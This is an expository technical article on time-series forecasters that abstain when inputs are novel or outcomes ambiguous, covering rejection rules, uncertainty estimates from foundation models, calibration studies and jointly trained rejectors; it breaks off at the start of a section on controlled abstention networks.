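# Abstaining from time-series forecasts when inputs are novel or the future is ambiguous

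## What does it mean for a forecaster to abstain, and when is it worth doing?

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand, air pollution or a share price, from its past values. A forecasting model, or forecaster, ordinarily returns a prediction for every input, even when the recent past is consistent with many different futures or the input is unlike anything in the model's training data. An abstaining forecaster can instead decline to give a forecast.

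Engineers first studied this "reject option" in classification, where a model sorts inputs into categories, and most of the theory still comes from there. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys that literature and lists benefits including better accuracy on the remaining predictions and savings in human time, since people need to review only the few cases the model rejects. But each time a forecaster abstains, somebody who wanted a forecast has to do without one or get it elsewhere. Abstaining is worth doing when that does less harm than the error it avoids.

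### The forecasting task and the selective forecaster

The forecaster f receives a context window x, the last T observations of the series. Each observation is a single number, or a list of numbers if the series tracks several variables. The forecast origin is the moment the window ends. From there, f predicts y, the series' values over the next S steps, which are called the horizon. An hourly air-quality forecaster with T = 168 and S = 24 uses a week of measurements to predict the following day.

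The true values are unknown when a forecast is made, and its error can be measured only after the horizon has passed. The decision to issue or withhold the forecast therefore has to rest on the input window, the forecast itself and the errors on earlier windows. In *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that a model with a good record on past data may still forecast poorly on what comes next, and that the usual error measures cannot reveal this in time.

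A selective forecaster is a pair (f, g). The function g looks at the window and returns 1 if the forecast goes out and 0 if it does not. In practice g compares a number with a threshold. That number is the rejection score, and higher values mean more reason to abstain. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, use a confidence score in its place, which is the same device with the sign reversed. They give two quantities that describe how such a pair behaves. Coverage is the share of forecasts that the system issues:

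coverage = E[g(x)]

Here E stands for the average over the windows that the forecaster will meet. Selective risk is the average error over the issued forecasts only:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

The loss ℓ is whatever error measure the user cares about, for instance the squared difference between forecast and outcome. On a test set of 1,000 windows of which the system issues 800, coverage is 0.8, and selective risk is the sum of the 800 errors divided by 800. (Work on prediction intervals uses the word "coverage" for something else, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. "Interval hit rate" is a safer name for that.)

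Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system can reach a very low selective risk by issuing forecasts only for the easiest windows, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that comparing models only on accepted predictions tends to favour whichever model rejects most. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. To choose a single threshold, a designer can set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk, or cap selective risk and maximise coverage. Alternatively, the designer can assign a penalty to each rejection and minimise the total penalty from errors and rejections.

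### Ambiguity and novelty

A forecast can have a high expected error for quite different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues separate them with a standard identity for squared error. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh training set from the same source, and averaging its squared error at one window x over all these training runs and over all the futures that could follow x. The average splits into a sum:

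expected squared error at x = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the futures that follow x. Bias is the gap between the trained models' average forecast and the average of those futures. Variance is the spread of the trained models' forecasts.

Ambiguity rejection applies to familiar windows where noise or bias is large. Suppose a share hardly moves in the week before a court rules on the company's main patent. In the training data, about half of such weeks were followed by a rise of 5 points and the rest by a fall of 5. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is "no change", which never happens, and its squared error is 25 every time. The training data already contain plenty of these weeks, so collecting more would not help, but a new input, such as a lawyer's reading of the case, might.

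Novelty rejection means withholding predictions for input windows that the training data would rarely or never contain. The training data doesn't constrain the models on these windows, so their predictions diverge. The survey's example is a classification task from sleep medicine. Van der Plas and colleagues trained a model to label sleep stages using only adult patients. Its accuracy was 77.7% on adults and 66.8% on children. They added a rejector built on an outlier detector, a program that measures how isolated an input is among the training examples, and it withheld the predictions for most of the children. Unlike ambiguity, this problem has a natural remedy, which would be to add recordings from children to the training set. Hendrickx and colleagues trace novelty to three sources: a training sample that misses part of the population, a category so rare that the model learns to ignore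 it, and a new kind of input that appears only after training.

Ambiguity and novelty are harder to separate than their names suggest. Ruggieri and Pugnana use ambiguity to mean only randomness in the outcome. They treat a badly chosen model as a separate problem, to be solved by passing the input to another model. Hendrickx and colleagues count the bias from a badly chosen model as ambiguity too. Their wider definition is more useful at the forecast origin, because a high expected error on a familiar window is a reason to abstain, whatever the cause. Hendrickx and colleagues also call ambiguity and novelty mutually exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with their own formula. The formula adds the terms together, and a window can be unfamiliar and also have an unpredictable future.

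The distinction between novelty and ambiguity affects how a rejector can work. A filter that reads only the input window, before the forecaster runs, is easy to add to an existing system. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, designers use such filters mostly for novelty, because judging ambiguity requires information on how outcomes vary given the input, which usually comes from the forecaster's own output.

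### A change in the inputs and a change in what follows them

Distribution shift, a difference between the process behind the training data and the process behind the data in use, also comes in two forms. The joint probability of a window and its future factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Either factor can change without the other. For example, if a supermarket chain that forecasts its sales opens a branch in a seaside resort, the new branch produces weekly patterns that no training window contains, so p(x) changes. If a competitor opens next door to an old branch, last month's sales look like any other month's but the sales that follow are lower, so only p(y | x) changes.

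A novelty detector that compares x with the training windows can detect the resort, but it can't detect the competitor on opening day because the window hasn't changed yet. An ambiguity score also misses the competitor then, because it is based on errors from before the opening. In time series, unlike in other data, today's outcome becomes part of next week's window. After a few weeks the input includes the depressed sales, and the windows may begin to look unusual, unless the training data already include slow months of the same shape. Feng and colleagues present their novelty test as protection against concept drift (a change in p(y | x)) as well as shifts in the data. A test on the window alone can protect against concept drift only to the extent that the drift has already changed the window.

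### From character recognition to squared error

The theory of abstention began with character recognition. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied how to recognise characters corrupted by worn printing and noise in the device. He assigned weights to errors, rejections (abstentions) and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Alternatively, he minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. Researchers applied both versions to regression, the prediction of numbers, more than sixty years later.

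Ruggieri and Pugnana trace Chow's rule to a further paper of 1970. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives it in a form where the classifier rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If the most likely class has probability p, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so rejection has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a classifier that gives its best guess a probability of 0.7 should abstain, because answering has an expected loss of 0.3 and rejection a loss of 0.2.

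The same reasoning holds when the loss for an error is not 1. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule for a finite set of labels, which is to reject an input when the lowest expected loss that any answer could achieve on it exceeds the loss for rejecting. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

Regression came late. Zaoui, Denis and Hebiri (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, could name only one earlier treatment, which took a different view of the problem, and five years later Ruggieri and Pugnana still found that the subject had drawn limited attention. The squared-error rule itself takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a forecast of a single number. Write μ(x) for the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes that follow window x, and σ²(x) for the conditional variance, their average squared distance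 from μ(x). For any forecast f(x),

E[(y − f(x))² | x] = σ²(x) + (μ(x) − f(x))²

To see this, write y − f(x) as (y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − f(x)) and square it. The cross term vanishes because y − μ(x) averages to zero. Issuing a forecast therefore costs at least σ²(x), and exactly σ²(x) if the forecast is the conditional mean. Rejecting costs c. The quantity to minimise is the average cost over all windows:

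average cost = E[(y − f(x))² · g(x)] + c · P(g(x) = 0)

A decision on one window does not affect the cost of any other, so the best policy is the cheaper option at each window separately:

issue μ(x) if σ²(x) ≤ c, and reject if σ²(x) > c

Zaoui and colleagues prove this and add that a higher c means fewer rejections and a higher error among the issued forecasts. They also link the result to classification. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1 and has probability p of being 1, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, so rejecting where the variance is high is the same as rejecting where neither class is likely enough. Feng and colleagues use the same average cost for forecasts of many variables over many steps. The derivation still holds when squared error is averaged over the horizon, with the average of the step-by-step variances replacing σ²(x).

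The cost c is in squared units, so a cost of 9 means that having no forecast is as bad as having one that is off by 3.

The derivation also limits when abstaining can help. The conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast from the same window. A fallback that reads the same window, such as a seasonal average, therefore cannot beat it, and a forecaster that issued conditional means would gain nothing by handing its difficult windows to such a fallback. Rejection is worthwhile if whoever takes over has other information, or if acting without a forecast is cheap, as when a grid operator can buy extra reserve for the day at a known price. Real forecasts differ from the conditional mean, sometimes by a lot, so c should be compared with their full expected squared error, which is σ²(x) plus the squared difference from the conditional mean. On some windows, a crude fallback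 may well be the better choice.

### A rate in place of a price

Zaoui and colleagues regard c as hard to choose and interpret, because setting it does not control how often the system abstains. They prefer to fix the rejection rate ε in advance and minimise the error on the remaining windows. If σ²(x) varies continuously across windows, the best forecaster with rejection rate ε rejects the fraction ε of windows with the largest variance. This matches the rule based on c when c equals the (1 − ε) quantile of σ²(x). With ε = 0.2, that is the value that σ²(x) exceeds on 20% of windows.

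*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) argues the opposite, that the cost of abstaining is easier to state than a rate. Which is easier surely depends on who uses the forecasts. A weather office with staff to review twenty cases a day can state a rate, while a grid operator that buys reserve power can state a cost from its price. A fixed rate, though, makes the system abstain just as often when every window is easy, and still issue most of its forecasts when most windows are hopeless.

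Both versions require an estimate of σ²(x). To get one, Zaoui and colleagues fit the predictor on data with known outcomes, then fit a second regression that predicts its squared errors from the inputs. They then compute the estimated variances on a separate set of N inputs, for which they need no outcomes, and set the rejection threshold at the quantile that gives the desired rejection rate. Many inputs can share the same estimate, which would make the rate jump as the threshold changes, so they break ties by adding a tiny random number to each estimate. The gap between the actual and target rejection rates then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

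That guarantee holds no matter how bad the variance estimate is, but it covers only how many inputs the system rejects, so the system may still reject the wrong ones. It also assumes that inputs are independent and come from one unchanging source. Overlapping windows from a single series are not independent, and the rejection rate may drift from its target once the data shift.

They tested the method on two public datasets, neither of them a time series: 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of airfoil noise and 546 records of chemicals' toxicity to a species of fish. They compared three standard regression methods (random forests, support vector machines and nearest neighbours) and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Some of the mean squared errors follow.

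| Target share of predictions issued | Random forest, airfoil | Nearest neighbours, airfoil | Support vector machine, fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.40 | 35.40 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 10.26 | 31.13 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 7.22 | 22.42 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 17.27 | 1.01 |

Rejecting half of the airfoil cases halved the random forest's error. The error of nearest neighbours also fell with every rejection, but even after rejecting four fifths of the cases, it was still higher than the random forest's error on all the cases. Switching to a better forecaster, where one is available, may reduce error more than any amount of abstaining.

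At the bottom of the fish column, rejecting more cases raised the error from 0.91 to 1.01. The rise is small compared with the variation between splits, but Zaoui and colleagues suspected a poor variance estimate. When they kept the support vector machine for the predictions but used a random forest to estimate the variance, the error again fell with each further rejection. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) later replaced the plug-in method, which uses the variance estimate directly, with a statistical test of the variance at the given input against the cost. The paper reports better results than the plug-in method, both in theory and in experiments.

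The estimation problem is worse for forecasting than these tables suggest, because a context window is a long input. Zaoui and colleagues bound the excess risk of their nearest-neighbour method, and one term of the bound shrinks like n^(−2/(d + 2)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each input. The airfoil data has a d of 5, but a week of hourly readings has a d of 168, at which halving that term would take 2^85 times as much data. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and real series have far more structure than it assumes. Still, it supports the complaint of Feng and colleagues that nearest-neighbour rejection does not transfer easily to long and complex series.

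### A worked example

Suppose three windows, A, B and C, occur equally often and have conditional error variances of 1, 4 and 25. Window C could be the week before the patent ruling. The forecaster either issues the conditional mean or abstains, and the penalty for abstaining is 9. Under the rule, the forecaster issues forecasts for A and B but abstains on C, because only C's variance exceeds the penalty. The table compares this with the alternatives.

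| Policy | Average cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue all | (1 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Reject C | (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 4.67 | 2/3 | 2.5 |
| Reject B and C | (1 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6.33 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Reject all | 9 | 0 | undefined |

Rejecting C lowers the average loss from 10 to 4.67. Also rejecting B lowers the selective risk to 1 but raises the average loss, because it replaces an expected error of 4 with a rejection penalty of 9. Rejecting every forecast would still be better than issuing them all. Rejecting only C is the best choice for any penalty between 4 and 25, and also under a budget that allows one rejection in three.

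So far, we have assumed that the variances are known. Suppose instead that C is novel, meaning that the training data contained no windows of its kind, and that the model estimates its variance as 2. A nearest-neighbour estimate, for example, averages the squared errors of the training windows closest to C, even if they are far away. If those windows come from a calm period, the estimate will be low. The true expected squared error is still 25, and the expected loss is the same whether that error comes from noise or from a forecast far from the conditional mean.

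The rule compares 2 with 9 and accepts C. The average cost is (1 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 2.33 by the model's estimates, but it is actually 10, the same as if the forecaster had no reject option. With a budget of one rejection in three, the fixed-rate rule rejects B, which now has the highest estimated variance. It issues forecasts for A and C, with a selective risk of 13, and the average cost rises to (1 + 9 + 25) / 3 = 11.67, which is worse for the user than never abstaining.

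Changing the threshold does not fix this, because the estimates are 1 for A, 2 for C and 4 for B, so any threshold low enough to reject C also rejects B. Fumera and colleagues found the same problem with Chow's rule, which gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the class probabilities are exactly right. In their example, the estimated probabilities are wrong where two classes overlap, and no single threshold rejects the correct region. They instead used a separate threshold for each class. On optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland, this was more accurate than Chow's rule at the same rejection rates, but they tuned the thresholds of both rules on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds. A forecaster of continuous values cannot use this method because it has no classes.

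Zaoui and colleagues also give a formula for the extra expected loss from wrong decisions. Each window on which the system departs from the optimal rule adds the difference between its true variance and the penalty for abstaining, here 25 − 9 = 16 for accepting C and 9 − 4 = 5 for rejecting B. Mistakes add little when the true variance is close to the penalty. They add the most when the true variance is very large but the system's estimate of it is small, which can easily happen with a novel input.

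Novelty rejection is meant to catch this confident error. It compares the window with the training windows and doesn't use the estimated variance. Feng and colleagues apply such a test first, then run the ambiguity test only on the familiar windows. In the example, a working novelty test would reject C and bring the average loss back to 4.67. A test that is too strict would also reject A, incurring a loss of 9 to avoid an expected error of 1.

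## How can a forecaster tell that the future is ambiguous?

Zaoui and colleagues needed a second regression to estimate how large the error would be. Many forecasting models already produce such an estimate alongside the forecast, as a predicted variance, a set of quantiles or a set of sampled futures. When several models run side by side, the disagreement between them is another estimate. Any of these can serve as a rejection score.

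### A predicted variance

A variance head is a second output of a neural network. Besides the forecast f(x), the network returns a positive number v(x), an estimate of that forecast's squared error. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) treats the outcome y as a draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean f(x) and variance v(x). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this distribution gives to y:

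loss = ½ log v(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2v(x)) + constant

As *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties* (2022) explains, the term with the squared error penalizes a small variance when the error is large, and the logarithm keeps the variance from growing without limit. Suppose the squared error averages 9 on windows of a certain kind. Without the constant, a predicted variance of 1 gives an average loss of 4.5, a variance of 81 gives 2.25, and a variance of 9 gives the minimum, 1.60. The best v(x) is always the average squared error of f(x), whether that error comes from noise or from a poor forecast. The forecaster compares this average with c, the penalty for abstaining.

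Training the mean and variance outputs together can leave forecasts poor on hard windows. The loss divides each squared error by v(x), so once the network gives these windows a large variance, their errors add little to the loss and training barely improves their forecasts. *DeepUQ* (2024) describes the result as an artificially enlarged variance with a poor estimate of the mean. It uses a modified loss with a setting β, where β = 0 gives the loss above and β = 1 gives ordinary squared error. An abstaining forecaster with this fault would reject windows it could have learned to forecast.

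### Quantiles and sampled futures

Time-series foundation models are forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones with little or no further training. Many recent ones, including Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM 2.5 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0, output quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome should fall below with probability τ. Training usually minimises the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile q and outcome y is τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. At τ = 0.9, a one-unit miss adds 0.9 to the loss if the outcome is above q and 0.1 if it is below. The average loss is therefore lowest when nine outcomes in ten fall below q.

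Designers often measure uncertainty by the width of the 80% prediction interval, which is the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles. For a normal distribution, this width is 2.56 standard deviations. Under squared error, an abstention penalty of 9 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3, and so to a width of about 7.7.

Many models output only nine quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% level. A 5% chance of an extreme price spike can fall entirely above the 90% quantile, leaving the 80% interval as narrow as on a quiet day. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that extrapolating from these quantiles to the 1st or 99th percentile is unreliable. Quantiles can also cross, meaning that a higher level gets a lower value. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) notes this problem for Chronos-Bolt, an earlier member of the Chronos family.

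Other foundation models produce samples. Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into bins, predicts a probability for each bin and draws one value at a time, adding it to the input before drawing the next. Sundial generates whole trajectories at once. The spread of the samples at each step serves the same purpose as the interval width, but it is a rough measure when there are few samples. With 20 draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%.

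### Disagreement within an ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If each has a variance head, the ensemble can pool their outputs into one mean and one variance. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the formula, which rearranges to:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

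Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 14, and each predicts a variance of 4. Their combined forecast is 12. Then:

average noise = (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4

disagreement = ((10 − 12)² + (12 − 12)² + (14 − 12)²) / 3 = 2.67

total variance = 4 + 2.67 = 6.67

With an abstention cost of 5, the ensemble abstains, although each member alone would issue its forecast.

The average noise, 4, is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members, 2.67, is called epistemic uncertainty. More training windows of this kind could reduce the disagreement by pulling the members' forecasts together, but they would not reduce the 4 if it is noise. Some of the 4 may be bias, because a variance head learns the full squared error of its own forecast. A better model or a new input variable could lower the bias.

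Disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble resembles the variance term in the noise, bias and variance formula of Hendrickx and colleagues, but that term assumes a fresh training set for every model. The ensemble's members all share one training set, so any peculiarity of that sample can shift their forecasts in the same direction without adding to their disagreement.

### Two likely futures

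A vehicle reaches a junction where it must turn left or right, and past vehicles have turned each way equally often. A few seconds later it will be 10 metres to the left or right of where it is now. The mean of these positions is 0 and the variance is 100. A Gaussian head that has learned this mean and variance perfectly puts its highest probability density straight ahead, where no vehicle goes.

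The variance of 100 is correct, and a user who cares about squared error should abstain if c is below 100. But a vehicle skidding on ice, whose position really is normally distributed with the same mean and variance, gets the same score. A user who needs the position to within 2 metres could be right half the time at the junction by betting on "left", but at most 16% of the time on ice. A user who can prepare for two cases, such as another driver who waits until both exits are clear, hardly needs the system to abstain at the junction.

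The forecaster has to output more than a mean and a variance to tell the two situations apart. Sampled futures would form two clusters at the junction. Quantiles would also show the split, with levels up to 40% close to −10 metres and levels from 60% close to +10 metres. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* suggests a mixture density, a weighted sum of several distributions, for cases where a single Gaussian is too restrictive.

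The shape of the distribution matters on ordinary data too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained different output heads on the internal representations of five foundation models. The Gaussian heads consistently gave intervals that were too wide. Heads using quantiles, mixtures or the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution did better, and about equally well.

### One score for a whole horizon

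A forecast has many steps, but the system usually decides only once whether to issue or withhold it. Averaging the variance over the steps suits a user whose loss is the squared error averaged over the horizon. However, the average doesn't show which steps are most uncertain. Step variances of 1, 1, 1 and 13 have the same average as 4, 4, 4 and 4, but in the first case the system could issue the first three steps and withhold the last. A grid operator who worries about the evening peak might use the largest variance, or the variance at that hour, as the score.

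Averaging also ignores how errors at different steps depend on each other. For example, a 24-hour demand forecast might have an error variance of 1 in every hour. If the errors are independent, the error in the day's total has a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.9. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance is 24² = 576 and the standard deviation is 24. The hourly quantiles are the same in both cases. Likewise, quantiles for each moment at the junction do not show whether a vehicle that has started left stays left.

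*Foundation Model Forecasts* points out that step-by-step quantiles do not determine the joint distribution over the horizon. *PathFM* (2026) introduces a benchmark for whole trajectories, on which strong accuracy at single steps can mask errors in the dependence between steps. Generating trajectories from the quantiles does not recover this missing information. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that sampling each step independently produces jagged paths. Its remedy is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen dependence. For quantile models, *SGA* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes to the opposite extreme from independent sampling. It draws one quantile level and uses it for eight consecutive steps, so that all eight are high or low together.

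Hu and colleagues tested how well horizon scores rank forecasts by error, using 11 foundation models and 27 datasets. On their scale, 0 matches an oracle that rejects the largest errors first, and 100 matches random rejection. The 80% interval width, averaged over the horizon, got 89.8 for Chronos-2, 93.9 for TimesFM 2.5, and no better than 88 for any model. Their own method samples about 20 futures, cuts them into pieces of four steps and merges pieces that look alike. Many distinct pieces and a wide spread at each step give a high horizon score. On the 0 to 100 scale, this method got 44.9 for Chronos-2 and 49.7 for TimesFM 2.5.

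That comparison probably puts interval width at a disadvantage. The test uses the last stretch of each series, so it ranks different series against each other. It measures error relative to each series' typical seasonal change, but Hu and colleagues describe no such rescaling for the widths. Without it, a forecast of thousands of milk cartons a day would get a wider interval than a forecast of a few truffles, even if milk sales were much easier to predict. Their own method merges pieces using a threshold that adjusts to the series. Before using widths to choose among series of different sizes, a designer should divide them by some measure of each series' scale.

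### How accurate are the quantiles of foundation models?

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 10% of outcomes should fall below its 10% quantile. Most of these studies measure calibration error as the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. If every level is off by 5 points, the error is 0.05.

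Adler and colleagues measured the calibration of five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on six datasets, ranging from heart rates recorded every second to monthly patent counts. None of the models had been trained on these datasets, except that Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had been pretrained on the retail sales data. The five models' calibration errors were close to or below 0.05 on every dataset but patents, where all methods did badly. Two baselines fitted to each dataset, the statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, were less well calibrated. The foundation models' intervals did not tend to be too narrow or too wide. But they became too narrow when a model had to feed its own forecasts back as input to reach a distant horizon, especially when it advanced only a few steps at a time.

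*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, again without training on the test data. It computes calibration error in three ways. The pooled error combines all steps and windows, so intervals that are too narrow at one step can cancel out intervals that are too wide at another. The per-step error is computed at each step and then averaged. The third measure also groups the forecasts at each step by predicted value, to catch errors that cancel between high and low forecasts.

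| Model | Pooled | Per step | Per step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-MoE-Base | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Chronos-Bolt and TiRex appear in both, and their pooled errors in the larger study are about 0.05, in line with what Adler and colleagues found. Most of the poor results come from the stricter measures. Newer models were not better calibrated, since Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 both had larger pooled errors than Chronos-Bolt. Sundial did far worse than the other models, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

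Calibration errors that depend on the predicted value are a particular problem for abstention, because they are concentrated in windows that users may care about most. Moirai-Small and Chronos-T5-Small both looked well calibrated on average. But when Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, and when Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion in Seattle, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile.

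Recalibration partly corrects a forecaster's intervals by replacing each stated level with one that would have been right on earlier forecasts. On daily Seattle traffic data, it raised the share of outcomes that fell inside Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Over 42 dataset configurations, a standard version lowered the pooled error by 37% but the strictest measure by only 15%. Because the same correction applies to every forecast, it mostly widens or narrows all the intervals together. This helps a system that compares interval widths with a fixed penalty for abstaining, but it hardly changes which windows a system with a fixed rejection rate will withhold.

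Abstention requires prediction intervals that are wider when errors are larger, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee this. Adler and colleagues point out that a model could ignore its input and always predict the overall distribution of outcomes. Its intervals would contain the outcome as often as they should, but they would all have the same width, so a forecaster couldn't use them to choose which forecasts to reject.

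In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) checked whether prediction intervals consistently contain the stated share of outcomes over time. They ran Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and air pollution, with windows of 256 observations and horizons of 16 steps. On bike rentals, the 80% intervals contained 78% to 82% of outcomes overall, but that share dropped below 60% over some runs of 100 consecutive forecasts. Errors were larger in summer, when demand peaks, and the intervals did not widen enough.

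Some variation between runs is due to chance. If forecasts were independent and the true hit rate were 80%, the rate over 100 forecasts would typically be off by 4 points. For the first four steps of the bike forecasts, the typical deviation was 7 to 8 points. Cho and Matteson reduced it to about 5 by rescaling the intervals with a GARCH model, a standard tool from finance that predicts the size of the next error from the sizes of recent ones. A record of recent forecast errors is also useful to a rejector, but a forecaster that reads only its context window doesn't have one.

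In simulations, how often a model's prediction intervals contain the outcome depends heavily on the series. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the 80% intervals of Google's newer TimesFM-3 contained 80% to 83% of outcomes on average across nine artificial processes, but from 58% to 92% in single scenarios. TimesFM-3 still came closer to 80% than the classical methods in the comparison. In the supply chain simulated in *ISOMORPH* (2026), Moirai's 80% intervals for demand contained 80% to 84% of outcomes, and those of Chronos 63% to 70%. On another target in the same simulation, Moirai's contained at least 93% and Chronos's at most 3%. A designer who plans to reject forecasts based on interval width should therefore check how often the intervals contain the outcome on the series at hand, rather than rely on a benchmark average.

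### Why the signals can be falsely low on unfamiliar windows

A model's own uncertainty estimate is hardest to trust under distribution shift, which Adler and colleagues left to later work. The loss for a variance head compares v(x) with actual errors only at training windows, so v(x) is an untested extrapolation on a window far from all of them. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) note in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that many neural networks continue in straight lines beyond the data, while models built from decision trees return the values of the nearest training examples. If the training data include no day above 30 °C, a tree-based model's interval is as wide at 40 °C as at 30 °C.

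Ensembles are a partial exception, because unconstrained members may drift apart, though they may also drift together. In the earlier example, the members forecast 10, 12 and 14. If the outcome is 11, their squared errors average 3.67 and the combined forecast's squared error is 1. If the outcome is 20, their squared errors average 66.67 and the combined forecast's is 64. The difference is 2.67 both times, which is exactly the disagreement. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on the classification of El Niño conditions, gives the same identity for class probabilities. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging the members helped, but it doesn't limit how far the average can be from the truth.

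Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?*, studied classifiers on artificially corrupted inputs, and deep ensembles became a strong baseline for uncertainty under shift. Lawal and colleagues ran a comparable test for regression on seven engineering datasets, with shifts that could occur in practice. For example, they trained on concrete up to 28 days old and tested on older concrete, and they trained a power-plant model on cooler hours and tested it on the hottest quarter. Eleven of their methods, including deep ensembles, networks with variance heads and quantile models, always returned a finite 95% interval. Under the hardest shifts, each of these methods' intervals contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average, and Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. These are not forecasting datasets, though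 one follows an air-quality sensor from autumn into winter.

A model's predicted variance can rise on unfamiliar inputs and still understate its errors. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) estimates temperatures in an industrial unit with a network that predicts a mean and a variance. On the unit that supplied the training data, 93.5% of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. On a different unit, the predicted variance rose, but only 65% of outcomes fell inside the intervals.

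Lawal and colleagues found the same pattern in ensembles under shift, which ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow. If every window came from the shifted source, a system that rejects a fixed share of windows could still use that ranking. In practice, unfamiliar windows are often mixed with familiar ones, and the system may accept the unfamiliar ones because their scores are too low, as it did with window C in the worked example.

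## Can a second model learn which forecasts will fail?

Interval widths and ensemble disagreement are by-products of forecasting, but a designer can also train a component specifically to decide which forecasts to withhold. This component can be an extra output of the forecasting network, trained together with the forecast, or a separate model that learns from the forecaster's past errors, like the second regression that Zaoui and colleagues used.

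### Training the prediction and the rejection together

The best-known joint design comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*. Their network has one output for the prediction f(x) and another for a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and it abstains unless g(x) is above 0.5. The user chooses a target coverage c before training. The network then minimises

selective loss = selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

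Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so if a network has a target coverage of 0.8 and an actual coverage of 0.7, the penalty is 32 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.32. A third output, used only during training, makes a prediction for every example, and its ordinary loss has the same weight as the selective loss. Without this output, the network would focus on part of the training set before learning useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong part.

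The argument for joint training uses the analogy of an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students answer any five. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who prepares all ten. But a network trained for 50% coverage may predict badly on the other half of the inputs, and each coverage level needs its own network.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage. An ordinary network that rejected the images with the lowest top-class probability had an error rate of 1.05% at the same coverage. The error rate at full coverage was 6.79%, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining, and training the network to abstain added little.

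Coverage on new images also missed its 75% target. SelectiveNet issued predictions for 80% of the test images. The ordinary network issued predictions for only 64% when its threshold was set on the training images, presumably because networks are more confident on images they have already seen. The remedy is to set the threshold on fresh, unlabelled inputs, as Zaoui and colleagues do. With 1,000 independent inputs from an unchanged source, the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use puts coverage within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

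### Controlled abstention networks

Climate scientists look for "forecasts of opportunity", climate states that make later conditions unusually predictable. A strong El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific, can be one. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems* (Barnes and Barnes, 2021) introduces a loss function that makes a network concentrate on such states during training.

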